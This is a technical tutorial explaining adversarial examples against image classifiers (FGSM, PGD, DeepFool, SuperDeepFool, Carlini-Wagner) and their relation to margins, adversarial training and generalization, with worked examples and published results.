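# Adversarial examples and adversarial training: FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, and what they show about margin and generalization

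## Classifiers, small perturbations and margins

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier mislabel it. Usually the input is a photograph, the classifier is a neural network, and the change is too faint for a person to see. Such attacks are older than deep learning. By 2004 spammers were evading linear spam filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Attacks like these are called evasion attacks. NIST, the US standards agency, lists them alongside poisoning attacks, in which the attacker corrupts the training data instead.

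The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack all find adversarial examples using gradients, the slopes of a network's output or error with respect to its input. Adversarial training uses such attacks as a defence by training a network on adversarial examples generated against its current weights.

Learning theory has long studied the margin, which is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes. For linear classifiers such as support vector machines, theory links a wide margin both to resistance against perturbations and to better accuracy on new data. A deep network that has learned to withstand perturbations should have wide margins, but whether it also generalizes better is a separate and difficult question.

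### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three per pixel in colour), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A network with $K$ classes turns the list $x$ into $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, known as logits, and the label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

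Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training also requires a single number that measures how wrong the network is. The common choice, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. For these logits, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights, then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes this gradient, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input while the weights stay fixed. The input gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. An attacker can use this gradient to change the image in a direction that raises the loss.

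Most of the experiments use the same few image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, in ten classes such as ships and cats. ImageNet has large photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The size of a change

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three common distances. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel.

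| Change to an MNIST image | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The single white speck is the smaller of the two changes in ℓ2 but ten times the size of the other in ℓ∞. An attacker's perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and its value is meaningful only with a stated norm. On CIFAR-10 a common budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞, which is eight steps on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74.

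Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify small ℓ∞ budgets by the limited precision of image files. Files with 8 bits per pixel discard differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not change in response to smaller differences. Larger budgets rest on the looser assumption that a person would not notice the change or would not care about it. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly.

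The attacks also assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture and every weight and so can compute gradients. Someone who can only query the model can often still attack it by training a substitute on its outputs and then using adversarial examples that fool the substitute. Attacks can be targeted, meaning they must produce a particular wrong label, or untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as success.

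### The discovery in neural networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed a targeted problem. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $t$, they looked for the smallest change $r$, in ℓ2, such that the network labels $x + r$ as $t$ and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The condition on the label makes this hard to solve directly, so they moved it into the quantity to minimize, which Carlini and Wagner write as

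$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\|_2^2 + L(x + r,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $L$ is the loss measured against the target label, so lowering it moves the image towards being classified as $t$, while the other term keeps the image close to the original. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose minimization method that estimates curvature from recent gradients, in its box-constrained version, which keeps every variable within fixed limits. The constant $c$ sets how much the distance term counts relative to the loss. If $c$ is too large, the image barely moves and keeps its label, and if it is too small, the image reaches the target but moves further than necessary. Solving the problem again for different values of $c$ finds a short perturbation that works, but it is not guaranteed to be the shortest, because the loss of a neural network is not convex.

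One of their MNIST networks misclassified only 1.64% of the test digits. Perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, or about 1.6 in ℓ2, reduced its accuracy to 0%. When they instead added random Gaussian noise until a person could hardly read the digits, about half still received the right label. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size. They also altered photographs of different things so that AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, labeled them "ostrich". Other networks, including some trained on different data, often misclassified the same altered images.

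Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, called the existence of adversarial examples "seemingly in contradiction with the generalization ability of the learning algorithms". A network can classify more than 98% of unseen digits correctly, yet practically every digit has an almost identical image that the network gets wrong. Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples have extremely low probability, so a test set hardly ever contains one, but that they lie close to virtually every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues judged the classifiers more harshly, comparing them to a "Potemkin village" that works well on naturally occurring data but is exposed as a fake on other inputs.

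Strictly speaking, there is no contradiction. Test accuracy is an average over inputs from the same source as the training data, and Mądry and Kolter point out in *Adversarial Robustness* that the inputs a system meets in use may come from a different one. An attacker also picks the worst input in a neighbourhood instead of sampling one. The rational numbers are only an analogy, because a network's logits vary continuously with its input. An image whose correct class leads by any positive amount therefore has some region around it that contains no adversarial examples, although in 2013 it was a surprise how small that region is.

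### Two attack problems and a training problem

Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted label, while fixed-budget attacks search for the change of size at most ε that most increases the classifier's loss.

$$\text{Minimum norm:} \quad \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)$$

$$\text{Fixed budget:} \quad \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

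In these formulas, $\hat{y}$ is the label the classifier assigns, $y$ is the correct label and $\theta$ denotes the weights. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are minimum-norm attacks, whereas FGSM and its multi-step variant, projected gradient descent (PGD), work within a fixed budget.

An exact solution to the minimum-norm problem would cover every budget, because it would give the smallest ε at which the label can change. The fixed-budget problem covers one ε at a time, and its loss is only a proxy for error. For example, if the first of three classes is correct, probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give the right label with a loss of 1.08, while probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give the wrong label with a lower loss of 0.80.

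Both problems are intractable in general for deep networks, so attacks give only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. A perturbation that changes the label proves that the boundary is at least that near, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is farther away, because a better attack might have succeeded.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed the fixed-budget attack inside the training objective:

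$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

The inner maximization attacks the current network on each example. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the attacked examples over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which the training set approximates. In practice, training alternates between the two, perturbing each batch of images against the current weights and then updating the weights. When ε = 0, the objective is the same as in ordinary training.

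Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimization, going back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They are useful here because they set a definite goal. If the inner maximum for an input is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed perturbation, and no attack within the budget can change the label. But this guarantee requires the true maximum. The loss has many local maxima, and an attack that stops at a low one makes the network look safer than it is.

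### Margins and accuracies

The input margin of $x$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. A minimum-norm attack gives an upper bound on this distance. The logit margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, caution that margins in the input and output spaces are very different despite the shared name. One forward pass gives the logit margin exactly, but no practical method computes the input margin of a deep network exactly.

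Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs that a stated attack has perturbed within a stated budget, ε. With a perfect attack, robust accuracy would equal the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose input margin exceeds ε. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested how closely this holds in practice. They used a minimum-norm attack to estimate input margins, then compared the resulting share with robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that is the common standard. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 for models of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

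The generalization gap is the difference between performance on training data and on test data. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, show that training accuracy is a poor predictor of this gap. Three of their CIFAR-10 networks scored close to 100% on the training set but 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1% on the test set. They had trained the worst of the three with a fifth of its labels corrupted. An adversarially trained network has a gap in robust accuracy as well as one in clean accuracy, and the two gaps can differ widely.

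### A classifier with two inputs

A classifier small enough to work out by hand makes the link between logits and distances visible. Let

$$f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$$

and let the label be A where $f$ is positive and B where it is negative. At $x = (0.8, 0.2)$ the value is $2.4 - 0.8 = 1.6$, so the label is A. The boundary is the straight line $3x_1 = 4x_2$, and the weight vector is $w = (3, -4)$.

In ℓ2, the nearest boundary point is the perpendicular projection of $x$, here $(0.608, 0.456)$, at a distance of $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2 = 1.6/5 = 0.32$. In ℓ∞, the distance is $|f(x)| / \|w\|_1 = 1.6/7 \approx 0.229$, where $\|w\|_1 = 3 + 4 = 7$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker reaches the boundary at about $(0.571, 0.429)$ by lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ by 0.229 each.

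Each distance is the value of $f$ at $x$ divided by the most $f$ can fall per unit of budget. An ℓ∞ budget lets every coordinate move by ε independently, so $f$ falls most when each one moves by ε against the sign of its weight. The first coordinate then lowers $f$ by 3ε and the second by 4ε, for a total of 7ε. Lecture notes from MIT derive the same shift, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, for any linear model. Under an ℓ2 budget, moving one coordinate further leaves less budget for the other. The largest drop, 5ε, comes from moving directly against $w$, so that each coordinate moves in proportion to its weight. Setting 7ε or 5ε equal to 1.6 gives the two distances.

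Hölder's inequality covers the general case:

$$|w^\top \delta| \le \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The $\ell_q$ norm is the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm, so $\|w\|_q$ is the most that a perturbation of $\ell_p$ norm 1 can change the score of a linear classifier with weights $w$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ norms are duals of each other.

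In the fixed-budget problem, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.1 lowers $f$ to 0.9, so the label does not change. With ε = 0.25, it lowers $f$ to −0.15, and the label changes to B.

Let $f$ be the logit of class A and fix the logit of class B at 0, so that the logit margin at $x$ is 1.6 and the softmax probability of A is 0.83. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the logit margin to 16 and the probability to almost exactly 1. The boundary is still the line $3x_1 = 4x_2$ and the distances are still 0.32 and 0.229, so the classifier is more confident but no harder to attack. Jiang and colleagues describe a related problem in deep networks whose units keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant changes the distances measured at the hidden layer but no classification.

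When the boundary is curved, an inequality replaces the exact formula. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) bounds the lead of the correct class by the distance to the boundary times the greatest steepness of the network in the region between. If $\Lambda$ is the greatest rate at which the logit margin can change per unit of distance, then

$$\text{logit margin} \le \Lambda \times \text{input margin}$$

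A large logit margin therefore guarantees a large input margin only where $\Lambda$ is small, and a network can enlarge its logit margins by becoming steeper. Ngnawé and colleagues note that the inequality also allows an input further from the boundary to have a smaller logit margin than one closer to it.

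## FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, attacks based on linear approximation

Both attack problems can be solved exactly when the classifier is linear. A deep network is usually almost linear over a short enough distance, and its gradient describes that local behaviour. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool all replace the network near an input with a linear approximation and solve the easier problem. FGSM does this once, while PGD and DeepFool compute a new approximation after every step.

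### The fast gradient sign method

Let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small change δ, the first-order expansion of the loss is

$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \approx L(\theta,\, x,\, y) + g^\top \delta = L(\theta,\, x,\, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no $\delta_i$ exceeds ε in size. As for a linear classifier, this means moving every pixel by the full ε, up where $g_i$ is positive and down where it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

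$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g)$$

The approximate loss rises by $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$, which by Hölder's inequality is the largest increase possible within the perturbation budget. Computing $g$ takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The attacker then clips the perturbed pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry. If $g = (0.5, -0.001, -2)$ and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is $(0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$, and the middle pixel moves as far as the last one although it contributes 2,000 times less to the increase in the linearized loss. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so moving the middle pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Under an ℓ2 budget it would, so the best step is $\varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$, which researchers call the fast gradient method.

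The earlier classifier $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$ assigns label A where $f$ is positive. At $x = (0.8, 0.2)$, $f = 1.6$. With the logit of B fixed at 0, the gradient of the loss is $(-0.50, 0.67)$, so FGSM lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ by ε. With ε = 0.2 it reaches $(0.6, 0.4)$, where $f = 0.2$, and the attack fails. With ε = 0.25 it reaches $(0.55, 0.45)$, where $f = -0.15$, and the label changes to B. The smallest ε that works is 0.229, but FGSM doesn't compute it, because the attacker chooses ε beforehand and FGSM changes each coordinate by that full amount.

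### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Researchers had at first suspected that the networks were too nonlinear or had overfitted their training data.

Their argument starts with a single unit that computes $w^\top x$, whose output an ℓ∞ perturbation can shift by at most $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$. If the unit has $n$ inputs and the average absolute weight is $m$, this largest shift is

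$$\varepsilon \|w\|_1 = \varepsilon m n$$

For an MNIST image, $n = 784$, so with $m = 0.1$ and ε = 0.25 the shift is 19.6. If the difference between two logits shifts by that much, the ratio of the two class probabilities grows by a factor of more than 300 million. For a fixed budget ε, the shift grows in proportion to $n$ because the small changes to individual pixels add up.

Random noise has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel moves up or down by 0.25, and every weight has size 0.1, the shift averages zero and has a typical size of $0.25 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.7$. The adversarial perturbation of the same ℓ∞ size produces a shift 28 times as large. This fits the earlier finding by Szegedy and colleagues that noise strong enough to make digits almost unreadable still left half of them correctly labeled.

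The original score $w^\top x$ is also a sum of $n$ terms, so a larger image may also give the correct class a larger lead. High dimension therefore makes it possible for a linear classifier to be vulnerable, but whether a particular classifier is vulnerable depends on how its lead compares with $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked several kinds of classifier with FGSM. Their softmax classifier is a single linear layer followed by the softmax function. Each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. Each unit of a radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs near a stored centre.

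| Classifier and data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged, MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values, so it isn't comparable with budgets on the 0-to-1 scale. On MNIST, a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this budget by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or background and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

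"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests FGSM on a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s. The model made errors on 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits attacked with ε = 0.25. FGSM is exact for this model, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget does more damage, because the score is linear and the loss always rises as the score of the correct class falls. A model with no hidden layers can therefore have adversarial examples for almost every digit, so neither extreme nonlinearity nor depth is necessary for them.

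The evidence for deep networks is less direct. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction by different amounts ε and recorded the ten logits of a maxout network. The logits were nearly piecewise linear in ε, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε. This conflicts with Szegedy and colleagues' conjecture that adversarial examples are scattered among ordinary images like rational numbers among the reals. According to the linear explanation, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and a perturbation only needs to be long enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient.

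The linear account also suggests why one network's adversarial examples fool another. If networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, their gradients point in similar directions. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples against a maxout network and gave them to two shallower models, a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When both the maxout network and the softmax classifier were wrong, they predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't account for all of the shared mistakes.

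FGSM's success shows that the gradient at an image points towards errors, given a fairly generous budget, but not that a linear approximation is accurate all the way to the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that on some datasets FGSM can't make a network misclassify every image even when ε is very large. If pixel values were unlimited, a large enough ε would make a linear classifier misclassify every image. Linearity also doesn't explain why the weights point where they do. A person looking at the signs of the weights in the 3-against-7 model sees nothing that distinguishes a 3 from a 7. A later explanation attributes adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people.

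### Projected gradient descent

A curved classifier with two inputs shows how a large ε can make FGSM fail. Let

$$h(x) = x_1^2 + x_2$$

with label A where $h$ is positive and B where it is negative, and let the inputs take any value. At $x = (1, 1)$ the value is 2 and both entries of the gradient of $h$ are positive, so FGSM subtracts ε from both coordinates. With ε = 1.5 it reaches $(-0.5, -0.5)$, where $h = -0.25$ and the label is B. With ε = 3 it reaches $(-2, -2)$, where $h = 2$ and the label is A again. The single step has jumped over the region labeled B.

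Projected gradient descent avoids this by taking many shorter steps of size α and computing the gradient again after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left( x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x^{(t)},\, y)\big) \right)$$

Here Π is the projection back into the budget, which replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this only requires clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1.

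On the curved classifier with ε = 3 and α = 0.5, the first two steps from $(1, 1)$ lead to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0)$. At $(0, 0)$ the gradient of $h$ is $(0, 1)$, so the third step changes only the second coordinate and reaches $(0, -0.5)$, where $h = -0.5$ and the label is B. Recomputing the gradient changed the path's direction before it could leave the region.

The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so recomputing it at each step, as PGD does, does not change the direction of the attack. For $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$ with budget ε = 0.25 and step size α = 0.1, PGD's first two steps from $(0.8, 0.2)$ lead to $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$. The third leads to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is outside the budget, and the projection returns it to $(0.55, 0.45)$. FGSM reaches this point in one step.

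PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image. The gradient at the image may be close to zero or may point towards a low local maximum of the loss, and a different starting point can lead to a higher one. An attacker with enough computing time repeats the attack from several random starts and keeps the most damaging result. Together, the steps must be long enough to cross the permitted range, which is 2ε wide for each pixel. With ε = 8/255, ten steps of 2/255 are enough. FGSM is the special case with one step of size ε and no random start.

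In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured how much the repetition helps. They tested 102 implementations of gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. To compare fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM with minimum-norm attacks, they searched for the smallest ε at which each fixed-budget attack succeeded on each image.

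For each attack, they plotted the share of images that the network still labels correctly against the size of the perturbation. A stronger attack makes this curve fall sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. They built a reference curve from the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. An attack's optimality score is 100 if it matches the reference everywhere and 0 if it never succeeds within the range of the reference curve.

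In ℓ∞, FGSM scored 62.9 and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, scored 94.6. The iterative method used almost 2,000 passes per image, against about 60 for FGSM, including the search for ε. PGD with a random start ranked just behind the basic iterative method. The random start therefore brought no visible benefit in this test, although the two implementations came from different software libraries and may differ in other ways.

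### How DeepFool finds a short perturbation

FGSM and PGD need a budget before they begin. DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary instead. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from a linear classifier with two classes, for which the shortest perturbation in ℓ2 is the perpendicular projection onto the boundary:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

For $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$ at $(0.8, 0.2)$, this is $-\tfrac{1.6}{25} \times (3, -4) = (-0.192, 0.256)$, with a length of 0.32.

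For a nonlinear classifier, DeepFool replaces $w$ with the gradient at the current point, $w_i = \nabla f(x_i)$, moves to the boundary of the linear approximation, and computes a new approximation there:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{f(x_i)}{\|w_i\|_2^2}\, w_i$$

DeepFool stops when the label changes, but often the points converge to the boundary without crossing it, so it multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02. In the linear example, this extends the perturbation to about $(-0.196, 0.261)$, and the perturbed input has $f = -0.032$ and label B.

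The curved classifier $h(x) = x_1^2 + x_2$ needs several steps:

| Step | Point | Value of $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| 2 | (−0.021, 0.048) | 0.049 |
| 3 | (−0.019, 0.000) | 0.000004 |

Each step reduces the remaining value much more sharply than the one before, as is typical of Newton's method. With a single variable, the DeepFool update is Newton's formula, $x - f(x)/f'(x)$. With many variables, the equation $f(x) = 0$ has a surface of solutions, and DeepFool moves to the nearest solution of the linearized equation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that numerical analysts already knew this procedure as the normal flow method.

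With more than two classes, DeepFool must also decide which boundary to approach. If $\hat{k}$ is the original label, it computes for every other class $k$

$$f'_k = f_k(x_i) - f_{\hat{k}}(x_i), \qquad w'_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{\hat{k}}(x_i)$$

The estimated distance to the boundary with class $k$ is $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_2$. DeepFool chooses the class with the smallest estimate, takes the step $|f'_k|\, w'_k / \|w'_k\|_2^2$ and then compares all the classes again. The class with the nearest boundary may not have the second-highest logit. Suppose the original class's logit is 1 above B's and 2 above C's, and the gradient differences have lengths of 2 for B and 10 for C. The estimated distances are then 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, so DeepFool moves towards C even though B has the higher logit.

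For other norms, the dual norm replaces the ℓ2 norm in the distance estimate, as it does in the exact formula for linear classifiers. With $q = p/(p-1)$, the estimate is $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_q$ and the step is

$$r_i = \frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_q^q}\; |w'_k|^{q-1} \odot \text{sign}(w'_k)$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For ℓ∞, $q$ is 1 and the step reduces to $\frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_1} \text{sign}(w'_k)$. If there are only two classes, the first step of ℓ∞ DeepFool therefore points in the same direction as FGSM. DeepFool adds a calculation of the length, and for $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$ it gives the minimum of 0.229 directly.

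### Why DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point

On the curved classifier, DeepFool ends at about $(-0.019, 0)$, a distance of 1.43 from the start. The nearest boundary point is $(0.313, -0.098)$, at a distance of 1.30. DeepFool does reach the boundary, but its perturbation is 10% longer than the shortest one.

Newton's method searches for any point where $f$ is zero, but the minimum-norm problem requires the one closest to the original image. After its first step, DeepFool no longer uses the original image to choose a direction. Each step is the shortest way to the boundary of the current approximation, but the steps can change direction, and their sum is then not the shortest perturbation that reaches the true boundary. In the example, the first step goes mostly to the left because the surface slopes that way at $(1, 1)$. Later the gradient points straight down, but the total perturbation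 still includes the leftward movement. The choice of class has the same weakness, because DeepFool picks whichever boundary looks nearest from the current point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy for this reason and say that it isn't guaranteed to be optimal, although they believed its perturbations were close to minimal.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, later proved a weaker guarantee for binary classifiers. If the boundary is near enough and the gradient never becomes too small or changes too quickly, DeepFool converges to some point on the boundary. The theorem doesn't cover the direction of the perturbation.

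They also checked whether DeepFool's perturbations had two properties that every minimal ℓ2 perturbation must have. It must end on the boundary, so that any shortening restores the original label, and it must meet the boundary at a right angle. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 network, most of DeepFool's perturbations still changed the label after being shrunk to about 90% of their length. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary, which should be 1, averaged 0.89 for LeNet, a small early architecture, but 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a larger residual network. On the two residual networks, the perturbations were therefore closer to parallel to the local boundary than to perpendicular to it.

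These cosines also bear on the linear explanation. If the modern networks were nearly linear between an image and the boundary, the gradient would barely change direction along the way and the cosine would be near 1. A linear approximation is good enough to find an adversarial example on such networks, but a single approximation is not a reliable way to find the nearest one.

### DeepFool compared with FGSM

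Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool and FGSM on six networks. They divided the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation by the ℓ2 norm of the image and averaged over the test set. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the average was 0.0019 for DeepFool and 0.047 for FGSM, about 25 times larger. They repeated the comparison in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, using the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool.

| Network | ℓ2, DeepFool | ℓ2, FGSM | Ratio | ℓ∞, DeepFool | ℓ∞, FGSM | Ratio |
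|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 3.5 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 5.2 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 4.3 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 13 | – | – | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 25 | – | – | – |

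The ℓ2 columns put FGSM at a disadvantage, because it is an ℓ∞ method and moves every pixel by the full ε whether or not the pixel matters. For a linear classifier, the FGSM perturbation that just reaches the boundary is longer in ℓ2 than the shortest one by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\, \|w\|_2}{\|w\|_1}$$

The factor is 1 if all the weights have the same size and about 1.25 if they follow a normal distribution, and it grows when a few weights are much larger than the rest. The same FGSM perturbation is the shortest possible in ℓ∞. On the four networks measured in both norms, the change of norm alone reduces DeepFool's advantage by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3. There is no ℓ∞ figure for GoogLeNet, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the ratio of 25 would remain.

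The choice of ε puts FGSM at a further disadvantage. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for the whole test set, the smallest one at which FGSM made the network misclassify 90% of the images. DeepFool fits the length of the perturbation to each image. If ten images lie at distances of 1, 2, and so on up to 10 from the boundary, a perfect attack that fits each image has an average perturbation of 5.5. An attack that finds equally good directions but uses one length for all the images needs a length of 9 to change nine of the ten labels, so its average is 9, about 1.6 times as large, solely because of the rule for choosing ε.

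Cinà and colleagues removed both disadvantages by comparing attacks within one norm and fitting ε to each image. In ℓ∞, FGSM's optimality score was 62.9, well above DeepFool's 46.8. In ℓ2, the fast gradient method scored 37.9 and DeepFool 40.6, though DeepFool from a different software library scored only 32.3. On this evidence, DeepFool has no clear advantage over a single gradient step with a well-chosen length. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had measured ordinary networks, whereas four of the five networks here had some defence against adversarial examples. One of those defences works by obscuring the network's gradients. Because the scores are averages over all five networks, they don't show which attack is better on an undefended one.

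Claims about DeepFool's advantage have nevertheless gone beyond the data. *QShield* (2026), which proposes a defence based on quantum circuits, repeats that DeepFool's perturbations are often "orders of magnitude smaller" than FGSM's. The largest ratio in the original experiment, from the ℓ2 comparison, is little more than one order of magnitude.

DeepFool had a clearer advantage over the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which also minimizes the ℓ2 norm. Its perturbations were slightly smaller on all four networks tested with both attacks. On the Network in Network model, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 for L-BFGS and 0.18 for FGSM. It typically needed fewer than three iterations. Its speed made it practical to estimate input margins for ImageNet networks, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say nobody had done before.

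### SuperDeepFool and later methods

Stronger attacks soon found shorter perturbations than DeepFool, as Carlini and Wagner did with theirs, but at a much higher computational cost. SuperDeepFool, whose paper has also appeared under the title *Revisiting DeepFool*, keeps most of DeepFool's speed and corrects the direction of its perturbations. It first runs DeepFool until the label changes. It then computes the gradient at the point it has reached, which gives the perpendicular to the local boundary, and keeps only the part of the total perturbation $r$ that lies along this perpendicular:

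$$r \leftarrow \frac{r^\top v}{\|v\|_2^2}\, v$$

Here $v$ is the gradient of the difference between the logits of the new and original classes. In the projection, $r$ is always measured from the original image, which DeepFool's own steps do not take into account. If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the label, SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool again from the new point and repeats the projection.

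On the curved classifier, DeepFool's first run ends with a perturbation of length 1.43. The projection moves the point to about $(1.04, 0.04)$, almost directly below the start, where the label is A again. A second run from there reaches the boundary at $(0.503, -0.253)$, which shortens the perturbation to 1.35. That is 4% above the minimum of 1.30, compared with 10% after the first run.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report much larger gains on real networks. The table gives the median ℓ2 perturbation and, in brackets, the average number of gradient computations per image.

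| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) |
| ResNet-50 after adversarial training, ImageNet | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) |
| Robust network, MNIST | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) |

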